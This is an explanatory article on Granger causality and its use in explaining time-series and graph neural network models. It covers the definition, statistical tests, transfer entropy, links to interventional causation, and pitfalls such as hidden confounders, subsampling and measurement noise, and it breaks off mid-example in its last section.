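# Granger causality as a basis for explaining time-series and graph models

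## Time series, graph models and what an explanation should say

Granger causality defines cause in terms of prediction. A variable X Granger-causes a variable Y if all available information predicts Y better than the same information without X's past. The economist Clive Granger proposed the idea in 1969, and economists were the first to use it, on data recorded over time. Researchers have since applied the same comparison to trained machine-learning models. They remove one input, measure how much the model's error rises, and call the increase that input's causal contribution. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) applies this method to neural networks that work on graphs, and uses these contributions to choose the edges that an explanation should contain.

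### Series, lags and errors

A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same variable over time, usually at even intervals, such as noon temperatures of 14, 15, 17, 19, 19 and 18 degrees on six successive days. A lag is the gap between two measurements, so yesterday's temperature is the lag-1 value for today. Most series resemble their own recent past, and autocorrelation measures how strongly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chapter 8 Autocorrelations and Autoregressive Models* calculates lag-1 autocorrelation by subtracting the mean from every value, multiplying each deviation by the one before it, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared deviations. Here the mean is 17, the products add up to 12 and the squares to 22, which gives about 0.55, so warm days tend to follow warm days. A series that swung up and down every day would have a negative value.

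An autoregression turns this resemblance into a forecast by predicting a series from its own earlier values. Penn State's *Topic 2*, a course page on time series, fits one to the yearly number of earthquakes above magnitude 7 over a hundred years:

predicted count = 6.45 + 0.164 × (last year) + 0.071 × (two years ago) + 0.269 × (three years ago)

After years with 10, 15 and then 20 earthquakes, the forecast is about 13.5. If 16 earthquakes follow, the prediction error (actual minus predicted) is 2.5. An error of that size would be unremarkable, since the three past counts account for only about 14% of the variation in the series. But that 14% matters in any test that compares forecasts, because another variable should get credit only for what it adds to a forecast based on past earthquake counts.

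A loss function turns a model's errors into a single number, and training adjusts the model to reduce that number. For forecasts the usual choice is the squared error, here 2.5² = 6.25. For models that sort things into classes it is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single case is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8, and 0.92 if it was 0.4. Both losses can be computed only if the right answer is known.

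### Message passing on a five-node graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as atoms and bonds, or people and friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) processes such data by passing messages between neighbouring nodes. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks each layer into three steps. The network computes a message for each pair of neighbours, combines the messages arriving at each node, and uses the result to update that node's numbers. In a real GNN these steps involve learned weights and nonlinear functions, but plain addition is enough to show where the information goes.

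Suppose a graph has five nodes, A to E, holding the numbers 1 to 5, with edges A–B, B–C, B–D, C–D and D–E. In each round, every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. After one round A holds 3 and B holds 10, so after two rounds A holds 13. In terms of the starting numbers, that 13 is twice A's, plus twice B's, plus C's, plus D's. E's number isn't included because E is three steps from A, and in two rounds its number gets only as far as B. Changing E's number from 5 to 500 would still leave A at 13.

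The computation graph of a node is the part of the input graph that can affect the prediction for that node. With two rounds, the computation graph of A contains the nodes A, B, C and D and the edges A–B, B–C and B–D. It leaves out the edge C–D, although it contains both C and D, because a message that crosses C–D in round one reaches B in round two and would need a third round to reach A. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give an exact rule, which copies every node for every round and keeps an edge in round ℓ of L only if its receiving end is within L − ℓ steps of the target. Here, the rule keeps only the edge into A in round two and only the edges into A and B in round one.

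Ying and colleagues observe that a node's computation graph, together with the node features in it, contains everything the GNN uses for its prediction at that node. The search for an explanation can therefore be limited to the computation graph, which narrows it considerably when the node belongs to a large network. This does not help when the GNN classifies whole graphs, such as molecules as toxic or harmless, because the computation graph is then the entire graph.

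### Explaining a model after the fact

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its part in a single prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes a common way to compute these scores, which is to alter or remove an input and record how much the model's output changes. When the inputs are graph edges, He and colleagues call this occlusion. On the five-node graph, it gives the following scores for A.

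| Edge removed | A's final number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | |
| A–B | 1 | 12 |
| B–C | 10 | 3 |
| B–D | 9 | 4 |
| C–D | 13 | 0 |
| D–E | 13 | 0 |

The two edges outside the computation graph correctly score zero. But the scores add up to 19, more than the 13 there was to explain. This is because the numbers from C and D reach A through B, so they count once under their own edges and again under A–B. Ying and colleagues mention harder cases, tasks in which an edge matters only if another path completes a cycle with it. No sum of separate scores can express the edges' combined effect in these tasks.

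We hardly need the table to understand the toy graph, because its rule is visible. In the earthquake equation, anyone can likewise see that the count from three years back has the largest weight. Models like these are interpretable by design, so the model is its own explanation. A trained GNN with many thousands of weights can't be read this way. People who want to explain one mostly work post hoc, which means they leave the trained network unchanged and probe it from outside. The explanation they produce is a separate claim about the network and can be wrong.

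It is hard to tell whether an explanation is wrong, because nobody has a list of the inputs that the network really used. The labels in a dataset record what each example is, but not which clues a network picked up during training. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper about heat maps for image classifiers, gives the standard illustration.

A network that recognizes a bird in a picture may be using the background, so an outline of the bird can't be assumed to be the correct explanation. Without known correct explanations to compare against, evaluators have used indirect measures of quality. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 such measures and several studies that found many of the popular ones unstable.

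One remedy is to build data in which only one feature indicates the class. The heat-map paper overlays circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes, which carry no information about the class, and then assumes that a network that classifies well must be using the shape. That is reasonable, but it is still an assumption. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead remove a component from an artificial input and take the change in the model's output as the component's true importance. Removal-based attribution uses the same formula, but with artificial data they can remove a component without leaving a damaged input that could confuse the model.

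### Causes in the world and causes of an output

Outside machine learning, the most common formal account of causation rests on intervention. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some background factors. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. Motivation (L) depends on background factors alone, enrolment (A) depends on motivation, and employment (Y) depends on both. Motivation is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The do-operator, written do(A = 1), replaces the equation for enrolment with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. This represents assigning everyone to the programme, regardless of motivation.

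Suppose that a programme has no effect on whether people find work. Half the people are motivated, and of these 80% enrol and 70% find work. Of the others, 20% enrol and 30% find work. Then 62% of those who enrolled find work, against 38% of those who did not. Yet 50% would find work under both do(A = 1), where everyone enrols, and do(A = 0), where no one does. Records of enrolment and employment alone could not show that the programme has no effect, because a programme that worked could produce the same 62% and 38%. Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that every causal conclusion from observation rests on some causal assumption that the observations cannot test. The judgement that motivation is a confounder also rests on such an assumption.

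If an analyst trains a model on those records, with motivation missing, it will output 0.62 for people who enrolled and 0.38 for people who did not. Enrolment is the only cause of the model's output, and switching that input moves the output by 24 points. But enrolment does not cause employment. The model question (what causes the model's output) and the world question (what causes what in the world) therefore have separate correct answers.

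Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the two with different symbols for a person's real characteristics and the values fed into the program. The values fed in cause the output by construction, even where the real characteristic is an effect of what the model predicts. The model question therefore requires no causal knowledge about the world, because one can change the inputs and run the program again. Answering the world question requires an experiment or causal assumptions.

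A feature's attribution score can overstate or understate the effect of changing it. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) built five small structural causal models and compared the true effect of changing each feature with its score under TreeSHAP, a popular attribution method for models made of decision trees. A feature that was an effect of Y scored high because it helped to predict Y, though changing it would not have changed Y. A cause that acted on Y only through another recorded variable scored low because the predictor could rely on that variable instead, though changing the cause would have changed Y a great deal.

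Some attribution methods follow correlations in the data, so they can credit a feature the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They then scored these features, and body mass index, which the model had never received, with Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. One version of the rule, which breaks the correlations between features, gave body mass index a score of zero, while a version that keeps the correlations gave it some of the credit.

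Chen and colleagues hold that the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to, and in their loan data the version that breaks correlations found the inputs that lowered the predicted risk fastest. A biologist wants to know about the cell. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the version that keeps correlations recovered more of the 40. That makes it a sensible way to choose genes for testing, but it doesn't answer the question about the world, because it would also credit genes whose activity results from the drug response, and the simulation contained none.

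*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that explaining a model does not explain the phenomenon, however good the model is. A check of reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a check of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon works. The job-training model would pass both checks, because it predicts the right employment rate for each group and the explanation correctly describes its only input. But if a ministry expanded the programme for that reason, the expansion would not help anyone get a job.

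## Granger's definition and the counterfactual it contains

In the earthquake example, another variable would get credit only for improving a forecast that already uses past earthquake counts. Clive Granger turned that comparison into a definition of cause. *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) traces the theory to a 1956 suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that one signal is causal to another if the first signal's past helps to predict the second.

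Granger wanted to find the direction of causation between two related series. For example, advertising may raise consumption, but firms may also advertise more when people buy more, and both may happen at once. Earlier econometric work had looked for this direction in the form of the equations and had given the order of events only a minor role. Granger's theory relies entirely on that order, because it assumes that the future cannot cause the past.

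### Two principles and an inequality

The definition combines two principles. A cause comes before its effect, and it carries information about the effect that nothing else contains.

Granger's 1980 paper, reprinted as *Testing for Causality* (2001), opens with a story that shows why order matters. A universe has just two random variables, X and Y, which are strongly correlated. The correlation has no direction, but if God, "or an acceptable substitute", reveals that X does not cause Y, it becomes reasonable to conclude that Y causes X. In a time series, time order can provide this kind of information, because whatever came later cannot have caused what came earlier. The real universe has more than two variables, so something else might have caused both, which is why the definition also needs the principle about unique information.

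To state it formally, let U be all the information in the universe up to time t − 1, and let U − X be the same information without the past of X. Write σ²(Y | U) for the error variance of the best prediction of Y(t) from U, which is the average squared error of a prediction that is right on average. Then X causes Y if

σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X)

The left side describes the full prediction and the right side the restricted one. Granger assumes that the series are stationary, meaning their averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time. Without this assumption, X might cause Y in one decade and not in the next.

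Granger defines three more concepts using the same inequality. Feedback occurs when X causes Y and Y causes X. The causality lag is the number of steps back at which X's values begin to help predict Y. Instantaneous causality occurs when the current value of X improves the "prediction" (Granger's quotation marks) of the current value of Y. Granger suspected that much instantaneous causality in economics would disappear if people recorded the data more often.

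Error variance is only one way to compare predictions. Chamberlain (1981), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, argues that definitions based on linear predictors are inadequate for discrete data, such as whether a person has a job. He uses conditional independence instead. Under his definition, X does not cause Y if, once we know Y's past, X's past does not change the probability of any value of Y. MathWorld's *Granger Causality* also uses this form and adds that Granger causality is always relative to a specified set of information.

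### What Granger conceded

In 1969, Granger called the use of all the information in the universe the "one completely unreal aspect" of his definitions. He replaced it with a set D of series that the analyst considers relevant. If D contains only X and Y, the test compares a forecast of Y from its own past with a forecast from the pasts of both series. This makes the definition usable, but the result depends on D. Granger warned that "spurious causality could arise" if D left out relevant data. He had in mind a third series that causes both X and Y.

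Granger made two more concessions to make his definition testable. The best possible predictor may be nonlinear in complicated ways, so he settled for the best linear one. He also kept the variance as the measure of error because it is easy to handle and interpret, though he admitted that a different measure might change whether one series counts as causing another. For the rest of the paper, he used "causality" to mean "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D", which is much narrower than the word's usual meaning.

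The definition also cannot identify a cause for a series without randomness. Suppose Y grows by exactly b at every step, so that Y(t) = bt, while X(t) = c(t + 1). Adding b to Y's last value predicts Y without error, and so does multiplying X's last value by b/c. Because Y's own past already predicts it perfectly, no other series can improve the prediction, so nothing can Granger-cause Y. Granger accepted that this may seem contrary to common sense in some cases, but he could not find a testable alternative that covered them.

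### Two regressions and an F statistic

The usual test fits two autoregressions to the same data. The full one uses p past values of each series:

Y(t) = c + a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₚX(t−p) + error

The restricted model leaves out the X terms. The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the b coefficients on those terms are all zero.

On the data used for fitting, the full regression can never do worse than the restricted one, because the fit could always set every b to zero. Even a useless X will reduce the error slightly by chance. The F statistic therefore compares the reduction with the error that remains:

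F = [(Sᵣ − S_f) / p] ÷ [S_f / (T − 2p − 1)]

Here Sᵣ and S_f are the sums of squared errors of the restricted and full regressions, and T is the number of time steps in the fit. If X does not help the prediction, F will be around 1. The log ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the restricted error variance to the full error variance. It measures the size of the improvement and is zero when X adds nothing.

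Take a case in which we know the true equation:

Y(t) = 0.5Y(t−1) + 0.4X(t−1) + e(t)

X and e are independent white noise with variance 1, so each value is unrelated to earlier ones. The forecast from both pasts is 0.5Y(t−1) + 0.4X(t−1). Its only error is e(t), so its error variance is 1. The forecast from Y's past alone is 0.5Y(t−1), because that past contains no information about X(t−1), which first affects Y at time t. Its error also includes 0.4X(t−1), so its error variance is 0.4² + 1 = 1.16.

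The log ratio is ln(1.16/1), or about 0.148. With 200 observations there are 199 steps to fit, since the first observation has no predecessor, and the full regression has three coefficients. F should therefore be about 0.16 × 196, or 31. If X's past did not help predict Y, F would exceed 3.9 only about one time in twenty, so the analyst will conclude that X Granger-causes Y. Y does not Granger-cause X, because X is white noise and its error variance is 1 with or without Y's past.

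With only 20 observations, the log ratio would still be 0.148, but F would be about 2.6. That is below the threshold of 4.5 for a sample that small, so an analyst could easily miss the effect. F measures the strength of the evidence, and in a very long series it can be large even when X contributes very little. The log ratio is the better guide to how much X contributes.

Granger came to distrust tests that fit and evaluate a model on the same data. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) studied whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, and held that forecasts of data outside the sample are the best evidence. They removed each series' own regular pattern, used the correlations between what remained to choose a model, and then tested how well it forecast. In the 1980 paper, Granger also recommended using data from after the sample period. Such tests are closer to the definition,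 which concerns prediction, because a regression can fit past data well without predicting anything.

### Transfer entropy

A linear regression can miss a dependence completely. Suppose a fair coin toss sets X to +1 or −1 at each step, and let Y(t) = X(t−1) × X(t−2). The last two values of X together determine Y, but either one alone leaves Y equally likely to be +1 or −1. The best linear weight on each is therefore zero, and so is the log ratio. X still causes Y under Chamberlain's definition, because knowing X's history changes the probability that Y is +1 from one half to either zero or one.

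Transfer entropy puts a number on such dependences. Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits if the logarithms have base 2, and the outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The transfer entropy from X to Y is the uncertainty about Y(t) given Y's past, minus the uncertainty given both pasts. In the coin example it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The paper *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses a version with a single lag:

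TE = average of log₂ [ p(Y(t) | Y(t−1), X(t−1)) / p(Y(t) | Y(t−1)) ]

That version would give zero for the coins, because determining Y requires two values of X. Transfer entropy doesn't require the analyst to assume a linear relationship, but the analyst must still choose how far back to look.

For Gaussian variables, whose joint distribution is the multivariate version of the bell curve, transfer entropy and the linear measure are the same thing on different scales. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, through the formula ½ log₂(2πe × variance). If we subtract the full entropy from the restricted one, the constants cancel, which leaves

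TE = ½ log₂ (restricted error variance / full error variance)

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved this equivalence for systems with several variables and many lags. In the example with coefficients 0.5 and 0.4, Gaussian noise would give a transfer entropy of about 0.074 nats (0.107 bits), half the log ratio of 0.148.

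A nonlinear method therefore can't find anything in Gaussian data that a linear one would miss. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) make this point in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, explaining that a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process must be linear. For other data, a nonzero linear measure still guarantees a nonzero transfer entropy, but the coin example shows that the reverse is not true.

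Transfer entropy's extra generality makes testing harder. Statisticians know the large-sample distribution of the linear statistic when X does not improve the prediction, and they use it to set thresholds like 3.9. Barnett and colleagues knew of no equally general result for transfer entropy and expected significance tests for it to be difficult.

### Withholding X and setting X

All these measures compare predictions of the same system made with and without X's history. The restricted regression omits that history from the predictors but leaves the system unchanged. Its counterfactual is therefore one of withheld information, namely what the prediction would have been without knowledge of X. An interventional counterfactual, which the do-operator represents, is the outcome that would have occurred if someone had set X to another value.

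Sometimes the change in the forecast equals the effect of an intervention. In the example with coefficients 0.5 and 0.4, suppose that X(t−1) is 2. Knowing this raises a forecaster's prediction for Y(t) by 0.8. Setting X(t−1) to 0 instead would have lowered Y(t) by the same 0.8.

Now suppose that rain in the hills raises one stream after an hour and another stream after two. Call the rain Z, and let nobody record it:

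X(t) = Z(t−1) + u(t)

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + v(t)

Z, u and v are independent white noise with variance 1. Y's own past doesn't help predict Y, because each value depends on new rain and new noise, so the restricted error variance is the full variance of Y, which is 2. The value X(t−1) equals Z(t−2) + u(t−1), so it contains the rain that reaches the second stream at time t, plus noise of equal variance. The best prediction of Y(t) is half of X(t−1), which removes half of the variance due to rain and reduces the error variance to 1.5.

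The equation for Y does not include X. If X(t−1) is 2, the forecast for Y(t) is 1, but if an engineer sets X(t−1) to 2 by opening a sluice, the forecast should stay at 0. The table compares this case with the earlier one, using one lag and 200 observations.

| | X acts on Y | Hidden Z acts on both |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance without X's past | 1.16 | 2 |
| Error variance with X's past | 1 | 1.5 |
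| Log ratio | 0.148 | 0.288 |
| F, approximately | 31 | 65 |
| Change in Y(t) if someone raises X(t−1) by 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The false cause scores almost twice as high as the real one, and more data would only make F larger. Y's past does not help to predict X, so the analyst sees a one-way link from the earlier series to the later one, as there would be with a real cause. Both of Granger's principles appear to hold as long as D contains only X and Y. If the analyst adds Z to D, the restricted error variance falls to 1 and X no longer improves the prediction of Y.

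Meek's *Toward Learning Graphical and Causal Process Models* states that Granger causality is not sound when there are latent (unrecorded) variables. Granger himself had described such a case to show how the definition may give "apparently silly answers". In his example, one series follows a hidden series A with a delay of one step, and two others record A immediately, each with its own noise. Either record, tested alone, Granger-causes the delayed series. Granger answered that the cause is A, not either record, and that the paradox disappears once A is included among the series considered.

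He also wrote that neither record would count as a cause if both were in the set, because they contain equal amounts of information about A. That does not quite follow from his definition. If A is white noise and every variance is 1, the error variance for the delayed series is 2 with neither record, 1.5 with one and 1.33 with both, so each record still improves the prediction slightly. Withholding one record raises the error variance by only 0.17, while withholding both raises it by 0.67. A series can therefore have a small withheld-information score because another series carries much of the same information.

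### When the two counterfactuals agree

An analyst can treat a Granger link as a direct effect if there are no hidden common causes, no effects within a single time step, and no exact cancellation of one influence by another. Wünsche (2024) states this theorem in *Time Series*, a set of lecture slides, for structural causal models in which the direct causes in each equation come from the previous few time steps and each equation has its own noise term, independent of the others.

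The theorem requires independent noise, which rules out hidden common causes. If the rain Z is not recorded, the noise in the equation for X is Z(t−1) + u(t) and the noise in the equation for Y is Z(t−2) + v(t). The same rain enters both, one step apart, so the noise terms are not independent and the theorem does not apply.

Where it does apply, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if X's past helps to predict Y, given the past of every other series including Y itself. The two directions of this statement need different assumptions. Suppose first that X is not a direct cause of Y. Then all of Y's direct causes lie in the past of the other series, and once we know them, only Y's current noise is unknown. X's past contains no information about that noise, so it cannot improve the prediction. This argument requires the noise to be independent and every effect to take at least one time step,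 but it holds even if effects cancel.

The theorem assumes faithfulness to show that, if X directly causes Y, X's past must improve the prediction of Y. Faithfulness means that no dependence disappears because influences happen to cancel exactly. An analyst who finds no Granger link and infers no direct effect is relying on this assumption. Inferring an effect from a Granger link requires instead that there are no hidden common causes or same-step effects, which is usually the more doubtful assumption.

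A variable's direct effect can differ from its total effect. Suppose that raising X by 1 raises W by 0.5 one step later, and raising W by 1 raises Y by 0.5 one step later, with no other route from X to Y. Raising X by 1 then raises Y by 0.25 two steps later. If the analyst includes W's past, X's past adds nothing to the prediction of Y, so there is no Granger link from X to Y. If the analyst drops W from the data, the link appears. Both results are correct, because the test concerns only direct effects when W is included.

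Someone planning an intervention usually cares about the total effect. Eichler and Didelez (2010), in *On Granger causality and the effect of interventions in time series*, consider external interventions in a system of several series, including repeated ones. Finding total effects requires following chains of Granger links, such as the one from X through W to Y. If no chain leads from X to Y, setting X will not change Y at any later time, provided the set of series is complete and the intervention leaves the rest of the system working as before. Even if a chain exists, there may be no total effect, because the effects along two chains can cancel.

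White and Lu's *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems* (2010) reaches an "if and only if" result without assuming linear equations or a complete list of causes. In their system, the outcome depends on its own past, the supposed cause, other observed variables and unobserved ones. The supposed cause has no direct effect if changing it while holding everything else fixed never changes the outcome. It has no total effect if changing it never changes the outcome, even through any of the outcome's intermediate values.

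Their main condition is conditional exogeneity. The outcome may have unobserved causes, but these must be independent of the supposed cause, given the outcome's past and the observed covariates. In the job-training example, among people of equal motivation, enrolment would have to be unrelated to any unrecorded influences on employment.

In slides for the article, White and Lu (2009) show that, under conditional exogeneity, a variable with no direct effect never Granger-causes the outcome. The "if and only if" version needs a weaker notion of effect, one that averages over the unobserved causes. Suppose that the outcome is D × U, where D is +1 or −1 and U is an unobserved fair coin with the same two values. Switching D reverses the outcome every time, so D has a direct effect in the strict sense. But the outcome is +1 half the time whatever D is, so D does not help predict it. The absence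 of a Granger link therefore rules out a change in the distribution of outcomes, but not changes in individual cases that balance out.

White and Lu show how the result fails without conditional exogeneity. If a variable has no direct effect but is related to the unobserved causes, some systems will produce a false Granger link. A false link is certain if the outcome and the observed variables determine the unobserved cause. The two streams are such a case because the unobserved part of Y is Y itself.

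The theorem settles part of an old dispute over whether Granger's and Pearl's notions of causality belong to different categories, one concerned with prediction and the other with intervention. White, Chalak and Lu (2011), in *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems*, argue that the two are closely linked because each relates to a plain notion of direct causality. They are right that a link exists, but it depends on exogeneity, which is itself a causal claim.

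White and Lu propose checking that claim with data. The analyst predicts the outcome from everything observed and tests whether the leftover error is independent of the supposed cause, given the outcome's recent past and the covariates. If this check finds no dependence and the Granger test finds a link, the analyst concludes there is a structural effect. If the check finds dependence and the Granger test finds a link, the analyst draws no conclusion, because the failure of exogeneity could have produced the link.

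White and Lu applied the procedure to daily American stock returns to test whether expected changes in eight economic announcements, such as the unemployment rate, affect those returns. The covariates included Treasury bill yields and oil prices, which may respond to unobserved causes and so partly stand in for them. Neither test rejected its hypothesis at any lag from zero to eight. White and Lu took this as a sign that expected announcements have no structural effect on returns, as one would expect if prices already reflect public information.

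The check can miss a mistake, as the two streams show. Suppose the rain and the noise are Gaussian and there are no covariates. The leftover error is Y(t) − 0.5X(t−1). Because it comes from a least-squares prediction, it is uncorrelated with X(t−1), and for Gaussian variables that makes it independent. The error would pass the check, the Granger test would return an F of about 65, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the first stream feeds the second. This illustrates Pearl's point about untestable assumptions. To find the mistake, someone would have to record the rain or open the sluice.

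## Where the criterion misleads on observed time series

The hidden rain produced a strong Granger link between the two streams, although neither affects the other. The other conditions for reading a link as a direct effect fail just as easily, and sometimes a real effect then produces no link.

### Effects within one time step

Suppose that someone records X and Y once an hour, and that X acts on Y within minutes:

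Y(t) = 0.8X(t) + e(t)

X and e are again white noise with variance 1. X's earlier values contain no information about X(t), so the error variance for Y(t) is 1.64 with or without them, and the log ratio is zero. Yet raising X by 1 would raise Y by 0.8. Granger's instantaneous causality detects the dependence, because knowing X(t) reduces the error variance for Y(t) to 1. But knowing Y(t) improves the prediction of X(t) by the same ratio, so the analyst can't tell which series is the cause.

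Fast effects can also make an indirect cause look direct. If X changes W an hour later, and W changes Y within that hour, then W's past does not include the value that changed Y, so X's past improves the prediction of Y even when the analyst has included W.

### Measuring too rarely

If the analyst keeps only every second or third measurement in the earlier example, Y(t) = 0.5Y(t−1) + 0.4X(t−1) + e(t), the value of X that matters most for Y(t), X(t−1), is not recorded. The last recorded value of X is older and affects Y(t) only through earlier values of Y.

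| Measurements kept | Weight of the last recorded X | Log ratio | Chance of finding the link in 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.4 | 0.148 | almost certain |
| every second | 0.2 | 0.028 | about 2 in 3 |
| every third | 0.1 | 0.007 | about 1 in 5 |

Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, found that in a continuous-time model, Granger causality shrinks exponentially once the interval between measurements exceeds the delay between cause and effect. The decline isn't always smooth. They found "black spots", intervals at which a real influence becomes almost undetectable, and cases in which measuring less often made the influence easier to detect. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, explains that modestly thinning the data can smooth out random fluctuations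 unrelated to the causal mechanism.

Sparse measurement can also produce false links. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which V3 affects V1, which affects V2 one step later. An analyst who sees only every second step misses the value of V1 in between, so V3 seems to act on V2 directly. Someone who wanted to control V2 might then intervene on both V1 and V3, when intervening on V1 would be enough. More data at the same sampling rate would not resolve the ambiguity, because different causal structures at the original time scale can produce the same structure at the sampled one. Hyttinen and colleagues therefore wrote a program that lists the original structures compatible with what the analyst sees.

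Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, treat the time steps missing from the subsampled series as hidden variables and use each variable's later, recorded values as proxies for them. Under their assumptions, this recovers the whole causal structure.

Averaging over time can also make a one-way influence look two-way. Let X(t) = 0.5X(t−1) + u(t), and let Y copy X exactly one day later, so that the only influence runs from X to Y. Suppose the analyst has only two-day totals. The next total of X depends on X's value on the second day of the previous period, which that period's total does not reveal. Y's total helps to estimate that value because it contains X's values from one day earlier. With one lag, the log ratio from X to Y is 0.88, and the false one from Y to X is 0.024. With 400 such totals, an analyst would usually report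 feedback. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) credits the general result to Tiao and Wei, who published it in 1976. Granger had already warned in 1969 that long sampling periods could make a simple causal mechanism look like feedback.

One remedy is to subtract the score in one direction from the score in the other, which in this example still leaves a clear influence from X to Y. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) tested this on simulated one-way systems, along with a second method that compares the scores with those from the same data run backwards. Neither method produced a false direction after thinning or averaging, and both were more reliable than the standard test. However, the subtraction can't reveal real feedback.

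Analysts can create a reversed link when they interpolate fast and slow signals onto a common time grid, because a value interpolated between two measurements depends partly on the later one. In *Directed brain-body graphs across timescales* (2026), a method that kept each signal at its own rate avoided a reversed link, but interpolating the inputs onto one grid brought it back.

Other causal discovery methods have these problems too. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found that both classical and recent methods are sensitive to the sampling rate and window length. It may also be hard to define a single correct graph, because a system can have one-way effects at one timescale and loops at another. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that breaks the assumptions of such methods one by one, leaves this case out partly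 for that reason.

### A noisy record of the cause

Suppose a thermometer outside a house records the temperature with large random errors, while an accurate one inside the wall follows the outdoor temperature an hour later. The wall thermometer's past readings improve the forecast of the next outdoor reading because they are a more accurate record of the recent weather than the outdoor thermometer's own readings. By Granger's definition, the wall's temperature therefore causes the recorded outdoor temperature, even though the wall has no influence on the weather.

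In *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007) simulated a case where measurement noise reversed the apparent direction of influence. The driving series kept 0.9 of its previous value at each step, and the driven series received 0.6 of the driver's previous value. They then added measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 to the driver, whose own standard deviation was about 2.3, and a little noise to the driven series. The driven series now appeared to drive the other, and the true influence no longer appeared in the results.

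The effect of measurement noise depends on which series is noisy. Nalatore and colleagues showed that noise on the driven series alone can weaken the true link but cannot create a false one in the other direction. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling*, prove a more general version of this result, and also that the distortion is small when the noise is small relative to the signal. In brain recordings, though, electrodes differ in their amplifiers and in their distance from the active tissue, and *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* warns that such differences alone can produce a false direction of influence.

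Nalatore and colleagues propose estimating the clean series first, by alternating between fitting a model of the system and using that model to remove noise. This restored the true directions in their simulations, where the data came from the kind of model the method assumes.

### A controller that cancels the effect

The theorem from the previous section assumes that influences do not cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be unlikely in most systems, but engineers build controllers to achieve it.

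Let X be the outdoor temperature, measured as random departures from normal with variance 1. It affects the room temperature Y two hours later with a weight of 0.4. The heating H responds to X after one hour and affects the room an hour after that:

H(t) = −0.4X(t−1) + w(t)

Y(t) = 0.4X(t−2) + H(t−1) + e(t)

Here w is random error in the heating. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the weather term and gives Y(t) = w(t−1) + e(t). An analyst who records only X and Y finds no link between them, although a cold spell would chill the room if the heating broke down. With a perfect controller (w = 0), neither the weather nor the heating predicts the room temperature even when H is also recorded, and an analyst might conclude that the heating does nothing.

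If the controller is imperfect, including H makes some of the weather's influence detectable. When w has variance 0.04 and e has variance 1, the log ratio from X to Y is about 0.03, because the forecaster can compare the weather with the heating and work out the heating's error. Without any heating, the log ratio would be 0.148. The missing link correctly reflects that a change in the weather has no total effect on the room while the controller works, but it would mislead anyone considering switching the controller off.

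Granger causality can also miss a real connection when the cause stops varying. Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026) simulated brain regions with known connections and changed the external input to one of them in *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*. When the input was very low or very high, the region was nearly silent or saturated, and its Granger score fell sharply although the connection was as strong as before.

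### Adding more series

Recording a suspected common cause can still leave a false link. Pelle and colleagues simulated a region that sends a common signal to two regions with no connection between them, and raised the signal's strength from 20 to 120. They found a false link at a strength of 40 when they tested the two unconnected regions as a pair, but only at 100 when they included the source of the signal. Because the second test accounted for the source, the remaining error probably comes from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear system.

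One simulation had seven regions with 42 possible links. Analyzing all seven regions together, with a correction for the number of tests, found the real links in almost every run and produced only a few false ones. Testing the regions in pairs produced many false links.

But adding a series can also create a false link. Suppose that rain in the western hills feeds one stream and rain in the eastern hills feeds another, and that the two rains are unrelated. A river gauge W records the sum of both:

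X(t) = R_west(t−1)

W(t) = R_west(t−1) + R_east(t−1)

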